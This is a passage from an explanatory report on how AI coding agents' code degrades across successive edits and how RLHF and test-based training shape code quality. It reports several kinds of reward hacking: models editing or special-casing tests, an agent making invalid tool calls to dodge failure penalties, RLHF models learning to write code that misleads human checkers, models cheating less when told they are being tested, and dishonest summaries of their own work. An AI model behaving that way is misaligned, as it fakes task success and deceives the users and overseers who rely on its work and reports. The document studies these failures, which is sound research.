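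None of the 15 models completed any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. This standard is severe because tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can fail every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for newly requested behaviour at 28.1% of stages, and all the core tests, which cover what the description states or shows, at 66.8%. Much of the difference comes from unusual inputs that an agent had to anticipate. Orlanski and colleagues publish no human score. Some hidden tests may also be too strict, as OpenAI found in other benchmarks.

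Agents did worse as the programs grew. The share of stages at which they passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. However, the later stages may be harder in themselves. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give some agents a clean, human-written program at the same stage. The study of three-change sequences made a similar comparison, and the agents' own code held them back only when it had failed tests.

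Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw (Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built on their own work through 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

### Verbosity and erosion

SlopCodeBench has two measures of code quality that do not depend on the tests. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function counts in proportion to its "mass":

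mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 13, and two functions of 49 lines, each with a complexity of 5. The masses are 13 × 10 = 130 for the large function and 5 × 7 = 35 for each small one. Only the large function is above the limit, so erosion is 130 ÷ 200 = 65%. If the agent splits the large function into four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4, nothing is above the limit and erosion falls to zero. Splitting a function can therefore lower erosion whether or not it makes the program easier to understand.

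Erosion rose between the start and the end of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. Over the eight stages of one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240. The model handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches and never wrote a helper function.

Orlanski and colleagues then applied the same measures to 473 human-written Python projects.

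| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All agents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Popular human projects scored about the same as hobby projects, so the result does not depend on choosing well-kept projects. But the verbosity measure is somewhat biased against AI, because the researchers based many of its 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen from agents and may have missed wasteful habits of human programmers. The programs also differ, since the agents were writing new command-line tools and the human projects include large, mature libraries.

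Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code as in human projects. But they compare one stage of a problem with one human commit, and a stage adds a whole feature while many commits change a few lines. A fairer comparison is how often erosion rises at all, which was 53% for the human projects and 77% for the agents.

The last row of the table shows that GPT-5.5, when given a list of bad habits to avoid, wrote code about as concise as the human projects and less eroded. It therefore seems able to write tidier code than it does by default. The instructions may also have made its code less correct, because the number of stages at which it passed every test fell from 29 to 18. GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote tidier code with the same instructions, and still passed every test at 22 stages. Most models' code started out better with the instructions but still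 got worse from stage to stage.

### How small faults compound

The copied helper in `find_user` shows how this decline can compound. One copy of the email rule does little harm, but an agent that doesn't remember earlier tasks may write another for the login page and another for password resets. Anyone who changes the rule then has to find every copy.

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of finding and correctly updating each copy, independent of how it does on the others.

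| Copies of the rule | Chance that one change reaches all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |

Now suppose the agent adds ten features that use the rule, and the rule changes once after each feature. With a single shared helper, the agent makes 10 edits, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a separate copy in each feature, it makes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 edits, and the chance is 0.95⁵⁵, or about 6%.

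Real copies of code are not independent. A single text search can easily find identical copies, so the true odds are better than these. But models often reword the code they copy, which makes the copies harder to find.

A missed copy also misleads whoever works on the program next. The code now contains two versions of the email rule, and nothing indicates which is current. An agent adding a feature may copy the outdated one and so spread the mistake to new code.

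## How human feedback trains a model to write code

When a coding agent writes a new copy of a helper function instead of finding the existing one, it is following patterns learned in training. Developers use human judgements to reinforce a model's good patterns, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method depends on what the raters notice, so if a faulty program looks right to them, training can make the model write more programs like it.

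### Example answers, rankings and scores

RLHF usually has four stages:

1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that agrees with the rankings.
4. The original model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

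A person who ranks four answers produces six pairwise comparisons. Developers need the reward model because the last stage of training requires scores for far more answers than people could read.

The reward model turns scores into predictions about pairs. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A scores one point more, it predicts that 73% will prefer A, and a two-point gap raises that to 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. During training, the developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and public leaderboards use it to rank whole models from people's votes.

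The formula also works backwards, from choices to scores. Take two programs for the BaxBench calculator task, a short one that would run any code a stranger sent and a longer one that checks its input first. Suppose 60% of raters choose the short program because it is tidy and gives the right answer. Then

r(short) − r(long) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model now scores the insecure program 0.41 higher than the secure one because it has accurately learned the raters' mistaken preference.

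### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

In the last stage, the algorithm looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has drifted from π₀, as the average of ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) over the answers y that π writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ rarely gave. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this drift.

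Developers include this penalty because the raters judged answers similar to the starting model's, and the reward model is unreliable on very different answers. Without it, training can push the model towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

The best possible solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the calculator example, this multiplies the odds of the short program over the long one by 1.5<sup>1/β</sup>. The table assumes that the model writes only these two programs.

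| β | Growth in the odds | Insecure program, starting from 50% | Insecure program, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 times | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 times | 98% | 94% |

With the weakest penalty, a model that wrote the insecure program one time in five ends up writing it almost every time, even though four in ten raters rejected it. These percentages only illustrate the effect, because real training does not reach this optimum and the reward model must estimate scores for programs that nobody rated. The same multiplication helps when most raters are right. If 60% had chosen the secure calculator, a weak penalty would have almost eliminated the insecure one.

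### Early comparisons with and without RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made RLHF a standard way to train language models. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. However, most of the requests were for ordinary English text, and OpenAI did not test whether RLHF made the models' code more correct.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) compared the model's exam results before and after RLHF. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and 74.0% after, so human feedback barely improved its performance, at least on those exams.

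Some researchers have collected written comments as well as rankings, since a ranking doesn't explain what is wrong with the losing answer. Anthropic tried this in 2022, using people's comments to get its model to write new answers, which raters then ranked. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improved the company's code model no more than a well-written prompt did, and presents a more effective way to use comments.

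### Corrections in words

Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and MBPP, a set of 974 Python problems for beginners. The model failed about a third of the problems in all 30 of its attempts. For each failure, a paid annotator picked a wrong program that looked easy to repair, explained the fault and corrected it with as few edits as possible. In one case the model had to add the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but its program also included zero and negative numbers. The annotator wrote that the code should ignore them. Each annotation took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

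The researchers then trained a copy of the model on 44 of the annotated problems to repair programs by following a person's comment. This copy tried to repair the model's programs for 128 other problems and wrote at least one version that passed the tests for 78 of them. The researchers trained the original model on those 78 repaired programs and tested it on 100 new problems.

| What the model trained on | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
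|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Comments and repairs by an InstructGPT model | 19–25% | 55–59% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| The copy's repairs, which followed people's comments | 36% | 68% |

Human comments raised the model's first-attempt score by 10 percentage points. That was three points more than repairs written by people, a difference too small to mean much on 100 problems. MBPP's own solutions were correct, but training on them did not improve the first-attempt score. Chen and colleagues suspect that the style of those solutions was too unlike the model's, while the repaired programs stayed close to what the model would have written.

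The improvement came partly from execution feedback, because the researchers kept only repairs that passed the tests. But the quality of the comments also mattered. Human comments addressed 1.8 faults on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's, which sometimes praised a broken program. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to shrink as models improved.

At least one company, Cursor, still uses written feedback. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company trained its coding model Composer 2.5 with both rewards and text feedback, for example after the model made an incorrect tool call (a request to read a file or run a command). The rewards covered success, brevity and elegance.

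### Learning from what users accept

Hiring raters is expensive, and a company with a popular editor already sees millions of judgements a day. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. The company uses these choices as rewards, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain with a simplified example:

- The programmer accepts the suggestion: +0.75
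- The programmer rejects it: −0.25
- The model suggests nothing: 0

If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. Making a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real formula also accounts for other factors, including the suggestion's length.

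The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Assuming that the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. That is a benefit, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the accepted code was better. A suggestion that joins an email address onto an SQL query gets the same 0.75 reward as one that uses a placeholder, if the programmer accepts it.

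Cursor later applied the same approach to its Composer agent, where it can observe more than whether users accept a suggestion. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model, checks for regressions on benchmarks and releases the next version. In a trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5 with real users, the retrained version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

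Composer also learned to earn rewards without helping users. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

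Cursor argues that this kind of cheating is harder when the judges are real users, who complain if the agent does not do its job. That is true of faults that users see, but most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of the edit, while a duplicated helper function may cause no trouble for six months. A reward based on the first hour can teach a model to write code that works and fits the request, but it contains little information about how easy the code is to maintain.

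### Which code developers prefer

Raters' preferences shape the reward, so several groups have studied them. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an add-on for a popular code editor that shows completions from two models, one above the other in random order. Developers accepted one or kept typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The ranking from these votes was unrelated to the models' ranking on three test-based benchmarks (correlations between −0.15 and 0.10), though it was closer to a ranking based on votes about chatbots' coding answers (0.62). These correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten models. The median vote took seven seconds, which is not long enough to find a subtle bug.

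Part of the difference may come from instructions about style. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took models' coding scores from LMArena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers, which had more than 800,000 coding votes. It compared these scores with how often each model's code passed tests and how often the code obeyed an instruction such as a maximum line length. A mixture of the two measurements matched the votes better than either did alone. On everyday programming tasks, the best mixture gave 40% to 70% of the weight to following instructions, depending on the type of correlation. On contest problems, correctness alone matched the votes better than instruction-following alone.

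Style and correctness can also conflict. When Zhong and colleagues added five style instructions to everyday tasks, the models solved about 6% fewer tasks, or 9% fewer when given the instructions one at a time. A model trained to match voters' style preferences could therefore write correct code less often.

To compare code on qualities other than correctness, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *CodeAlignBench*, showed 30 developers pairs of programs that both passed every test. The developers chose one program and wrote instructions that would improve the other, typically to use more descriptive names or avoid recursion. Ten models then tried to follow such instructions. They succeeded more often when the instruction came as a comment on a first draft than when it was part of the original request. The median difference was 15 to 24 percentage points, depending on the programming language.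 This supports METR's caution about its study of maintainers, in which agents had one attempt and no review comments.

Developers also disagree with each other. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 programmers rated 2,944 pairs of Python programs on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments or how far the code was split into functions. Three programmers rated each pair, and their ratings differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for ratings picked at random. For comments the average difference was 1.93, so one programmer's opinion was almost useless for predicting another's.

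When raters split evenly between two answers, the reward formula scores both the same and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If a company hires only a few raters, the model may learn their personal tastes. One solution is to train separate versions for different groups, and Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates preferences that have a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those that do not, such as conciseness. Tests and scanners can check much of the first group automatically, so human ratings are most needed for matters of taste, where Mokhova's programmers disagreed so much.

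### Programs that convince the raters

Raters can judge a program better if they can run it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a voting website that runs two models' programs and shows the results side by side. In one example, two models wrote a photo gallery page and both versions of the code looked reasonable, but only one produced a good page. But running a program doesn't reveal every fault, and training can teach a model to write programs whose faults don't show.

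Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared one model before and after RLHF. The starting model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder that they had trained to imitate correct solutions to difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience judged whether the programs that the two versions wrote for 250 problems were correct, without knowing which version had written each one. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers checked each program with a much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

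| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that the students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, but the share that was correct barely changed. The students checked the RLHF model's programs no less carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

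The RLHF model had become good at passing the kind of tests that people write in a hurry. Its incorrect programs often passed all three to five of a student's tests, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the student's tests. The RLHF model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to maintain. The students found them hard to read and relied on tests instead.

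Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so in the programming experiment they rewarded the code-writing model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this substitute because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It also matched the students' judgements almost as well as the students matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). These similarities suggest that the results are relevant to training on human ratings, and don't only show the danger of training on weak tests.

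A second experiment, on reading comprehension, is less open to the objection because it used two reward models trained on real human judgements. People's acceptance of wrong answers still rose by about 24 percentage points with each. When the researchers instead rewarded the programming model for passing every test, its code became more correct and misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the raters' limited ability to check answers rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

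The size of the effect is less certain. Ten students judged programs from one small model, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). Professional reviewers with an hour for each program would surely catch more mistakes, but a company that hired them would collect far fewer ratings.

### AI critics for human raters

Developers can give raters an assistant that looks for bugs they might miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reads a request and the code written for it and lists the faults it finds.

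OpenAI also trained CriticGPT with RLHF, but the raters ranked code reviews instead of programs. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then compared several AI reviews of the altered code with their own description. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which reviews had found it. Without this step, the raters agreed less often and the resulting critics were worse.

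In one example, ChatGPT had answered the file task from Perry's experiment, in which a program may open files from one permitted folder only. It checked whether the file's location began with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that this check is insecure, because another folder can have a similar name:

```python
path = "/safedir-old/passwords.txt"
path.startswith("/safedir")   # True, but this is a different folder
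```

A rater who tried one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder would see the program behave correctly both times.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases when the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, and in more than 80% when contractors had inserted them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They were typical of the people who rated answers for ChatGPT, and the researchers expected some specialists to do better. But CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews reported fewer of both than CriticGPT alone, and wrote more complete reviews than contractors working without it.

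McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT review answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a person used the review to check the answer again, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without a review, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. Even so, many of the "flawless" answers had serious faults, and the reward model was trained on those ratings.

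The most important test would have been to train one model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help and another on ordinary ratings, then compare their code. OpenAI did not do this because it would have been too expensive. Better ratings would probably help, but raters who all rely on the same critic will tend to miss the same bugs. Some mistakes cancel out when raters work alone, but optimisation amplifies consistent mistakes like the preference for the insecure calculator.

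Developers can also replace the human raters with a model. Mokhova and colleagues tested 13 models as judges by showing each one pairs of options in both orders. A reliable judge would choose the same option both times. In the basic version of the test, gpt-5-mini did so in 63% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, and Prometheus-13B, a model built to judge other models' output, in none. The questions were about style, which has no right answer, but a choice that depends on the order of the options doesn't reflect a preference about style. AI judges seem to do better with more evidence. In the BigCodeArena study, most of them agreed with human votes more often when they were also given the results of running the code.

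### Effects that companies do not publish

OpenAI's paper on CriticGPT confirms that people rated code during ChatGPT's training. It doesn't report how much those ratings improved ChatGPT's code, and AI companies rarely publish such figures for their current models. They combine imitation, human ratings, AI judges and execution feedback, then release a single model. To show the effect of human ratings alone, a company would have to train a second version without them and publish both results.

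Cursor's trial is the nearest equivalent for a commercial coding agent, and the improvements were only 2% to 3%. However, the model had already been trained extensively, so the trial measured what users' reactions added at the end, not the total effect of human feedback. The experiments by Chen and Wen isolate the effect of feedback much better, but both used small models that are now years out of date.

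Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between two current models comes from human feedback. Maintainers who reviewed code for METR, for example, found GPT-5's code considerably lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models, although it passed the tests about as often. Anthropic may have used better raters or given more weight to readability, but different pre-training data or a different mix of tests could have had the same effect.

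## Training on tests and program analysis

Raters accept some faulty programs because they have to judge how a program will behave from reading it and running a few quick tests. A computer can run the program against a full set of tests, and developers can train a model on the results. This signal, called execution feedback, is also much cheaper than human judgement, because a computer can run twenty small tests in seconds. Rating code often takes specialists who know where the code will be used, according to Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, call training on automatic checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

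### One training step

A training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. Software runs each program against the tests and turns the result into a number, the reward.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, such as the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that programs above the baseline become more likely and programs below it less likely.

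Developers repeat this over thousands of tasks. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which gives a program a reward of +1 if it passes every test, −0.3 if it fails a test, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. Suppose a model writes five versions of `find_user`, and each is run on the three tests from the first section.

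| Version | Result | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a placeholder in the query | Passes every test | +1 | +0.98 |
| Joins the address onto the query | Passes every test | +1 | +0.98 |
| Forgets to lower the capitals | Fails a test | −0.3 | −0.32 |
| Misspells a variable's name | Crashes | −0.6 | −0.62 |
| Leaves out a bracket | Does not compile | −1 | −1.02 |

The step makes the three broken versions less likely, but it raises the probability of the secure and vulnerable versions by the same amount, because no test input contains an apostrophe.

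More recent training methods typically subtract the group's average. Shojaee and colleagues instead used a second model to predict the reward. They also kept RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, and added points for code structured like a human solution.

### From CodeRL to reasoning models

The first gains from this kind of training were small. *CodeRL* (2022) trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on problems from coding websites. Before the test rewards, the model solved 100 of 5,000 new problems on its first attempt. Further practice at copying human solutions lowered this to 75, and test rewards alone lowered it to 82. Combining the two raised it to 110.

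The results for PPOCoder are harder to interpret. *RLTF* (2023) notes that PPOCoder's published scores differ from CodeRL's on the same benchmark, and that PPOCoder's exact evaluation process is uncertain. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by applying each method to the same model, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder.

| Further training | Solved on the first attempt |
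|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Copying correct solutions | 29.8% |
| Ordinary test rewards | 31.7% |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% |
| StepCoder | 36.1% |

StepCoder makes two changes to ordinary training with test rewards. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem has no success to learn from, so StepCoder first gives it most of a correct solution and asks it to write only the end. As the model improves, it receives less of the solution. StepCoder also excludes code that the tests never ran from the training update. In one example, an input ran only 75% of a program, so the result didn't show whether the other quarter was correct. Ordinary training rewards that quarter too, even if it is wrong. Starting from partial solutions improved results more than excluding unexecuted code did.

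Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, made this kind of training standard. DeepSeek trained R1 (2025) on programming tasks with rewards from unit tests. Coding agents can learn the same way, but the reward may come only after dozens of edits and commands. Companies don't publish how much the tests alone improved their commercial models, so the evidence comes from small models.

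In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on test rewards alone. Its success rate rose from 59.0% to 66.7% on general programming problems and from 29.9% to 78.0% on a set of security-related tasks. Much of the security gain probably came from learning what these particular tasks required, since a copy of the model that simply imitated correct solutions reached 86.6%.

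The gains are smaller when the model already does well. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used test rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model and raised its HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%, or five more problems out of 164. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer contest problems, fell slightly, from 29.7% to 29.1%.

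### What the tests leave out

Yao and colleagues also measured what happens to the qualities that tests ignore. They built 85 test tasks in which a program has to query a database, and checked each answer for SQL injection with a static analyser of their own. They compared four copies of the model:

| Reward during training | Programs that work | Programs with no injection finding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
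| No further training | 55 | 75 | 50 |
| Tests only | 74 | 5 | 3 |
| Analyser only | 54 | 85 | 54 |
| Tests and analyser | 73 | 85 | 73 |

Training on tests made the model better at writing queries but almost eliminated the secure ones. Although the tests did not directly reward insecurity, training would have amplified the difference if queries built by joining text passed even slightly more often than queries with placeholders. Training on human ratings likewise amplifies a mild preference among raters for an insecure calculator.

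Training on tests did not always do this much damage. On the mixed set of security tasks, test rewards lowered the share of programs without a finding only from 39.0% to 34.8%. The share that were both correct and free of findings rose from 11.0% to 28.7%, because many more programs worked. On the general problems, the share that passed a maintainability check barely changed, from 15.8% to 15.0%. So training on tests usually does little to improve other qualities, and the SQL result shows that it can also remove a good coding practice that the model already followed.

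### Test gaming

A model trained to pass tests may learn to pass them without doing the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this in *ImpossibleBench*. They took problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and altered the tests to contradict the descriptions. For example, the altered test for a function that recognises prime numbers might require it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions ruled out changing the tests or writing code just to fit them, so every pass is test gaming.

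| Situation | How often GPT-5 gamed the tests |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one wrong expected answer | 76% |
| SWE-bench, two tests that contradict each other | 54% |
| The same, with looser instructions | 66% |
| The same, with the option of flagging the task for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one wrong expected answer | 2.9% |

Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned whatever it expected. The rates of gaming on these contradictory tasks don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But they vary so much with the setting that developers can do a lot to reduce test gaming. Hiding the tests almost eliminated it, though agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents try again after a failure raised success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, averaged over the models, but also raised gaming on the contradictory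 ones from 33% to 38%.

ImpossibleBench cannot show that training caused models to exploit tests, but training plausibly could have. If a training task contains a wrong test, a program that special-cases the test earns the reward and a correct program does not. OpenAI's audits found many faulty tests even in well-known benchmarks, and training sets get much less scrutiny.

Companies now report the problem themselves. Taucher (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to write solutions that fitted only the tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the instructions discouraged it. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% without those instructions and 37.5% with them.

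More recent models look better still, but the measurements are becoming harder to trust. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, Claude Fable 5.2 took them about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers one task. Still, if a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, a low rate in a test may be weak evidence of how it behaves in a company's codebase.

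### Rewarding quality with static analysis

Training can reward the neglected qualities too. Yao and colleagues gave test results and the analyser's findings equal weight in the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of programs with no analyser findings on the mixed security tasks rose from 34.8% with test rewards alone to 82.9%, while the share of working programs fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 75.6%. On the general problems, the share that passed the maintainability check rose from 15.0% to 92.3%, with no loss of correctness. Asking the untrained model for maintainable code had produced a share of only 23.1%. The loss of correctness was much larger for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose share of working programs on the mixed security tasks fell from 73.2% to 58.5%.

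These gains are large, but they cover a narrow idea of quality. The maintainability check was MyPy, which mainly looks for missing or inconsistent type labels in Python, such as a label stating that an email address is text. A copy of `normalise_email` with correct labels passes this check. The security figures come from the same analyser that supplied the rewards, so the absence of findings means that the model learned to satisfy that analyser.

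*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with Yao's analyser as the security reward and tested them on new tasks. In the smaller model, the share of programs that were both correct and secure eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. The same happened when a learned reward model scored security instead. A model can therefore over-optimise an automatic check just as it can over-optimise a reward model built from human ratings.

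A reward based on an analyser's findings also needs to include a check that the code works. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for code in which the analyser found no problems, it produced empty programs and comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. When Jain and colleagues rewarded a model only for code that compiled, it wrote nonsense that compiled. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) guards against this without tests, by penalising a program whose length or structure differs too much from what the model wrote before training. That keeps the model from simply deleting code, but it may also discourage repairs that need a different design.

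A quality reward can also have no effect because every program gets the same score. In the pilot for *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a security scanner found no problems in any program from any model, so every program got full marks for security.

Static analysis can partly replace tests as well as supplement them. Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards on four models and found that static checking improved three of them. It also cut training time by up to half for some because it doesn't require running the programs. The differences were small, though. On HumanEval, static checking helped one of the three models solve one more problem, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved five fewer. Combining rewards was also risky. DiffuCoder, a model that drafts a whole program and then refines it instead of writing from left to right, fell from 65.2% to 47.6% on HumanEval when it received rewards for both correct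 formatting and passing tests. Introducing the rewards one at a time, with static checking among them, avoided most of this drop.

### Rewards from rubrics

Rubrics can cover qualities that no analysis tool has a rule for. Some researchers now have a language model write the rubric and grade the agent against it, and they use the grade as a reward. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes a new rubric for each bug report. The rubric can list the files that matter, the kind of edit to make and a reasonable number of steps, with a weight for each. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) grades an agent's individual actions, for example on how much useful information they produce and whether they repeat earlier mistakes. The agent therefore gets feedback during a long task and not only at the end.

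These rubrics mostly reward good working habits, so they will probably increase the number of solved tasks before they make code more readable. Some can also cover maintainability. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) gives its rubric-writing model guidelines that allow a criterion to cover some details of a change only if the change visibly creates a concrete risk, such as a risk to maintainability. The guidelines also rule out vague criteria such as "thoroughness" unless the rubric defines the evidence for them.

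A rubric could penalise the copied helper in `find_user` with one line, "calls `normalise_email` and does not repeat its steps". But the model that writes the rubric would first have to find `normalise_email` in the codebase, which the agent failed to do. The model that grades the code may also be unreliable. In the study by Mokhova and colleagues, AI judges of style often changed their choice when the options appeared in reverse order.

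### Do rewards explain the weaknesses?

These experiments suggest an explanation for much of the disagreement about AI code. Models may do well on work that a computer can check, because training rewards it, and poorly on other work.

A good deal of evidence fits the idea that training on tests mainly improves what tests check. AI systems now beat the best human contestants at programming contests, where a grader checks every answer immediately. Yet the project maintainers in METR's study would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that, on 200 tasks from real projects, 59.8% of the model's solutions worked but only 19.0% were secure. Compagna's company sells security tools, but SusVibes found a similar gap in an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for users whose coding agent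 repeats existing code instead of consolidating it, so duplication is still a problem in one of the strongest models available. GPT-5.5 wrote tidier code once Orlanski's team told it which habits to avoid, as one would expect if nothing in its training had rewarded tidiness.

Other findings don't fit so well:

- METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier Claude models mainly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests do not measure.
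- No unit test checks whether a model describes its own code truthfully. But the rate of dishonest summaries fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).
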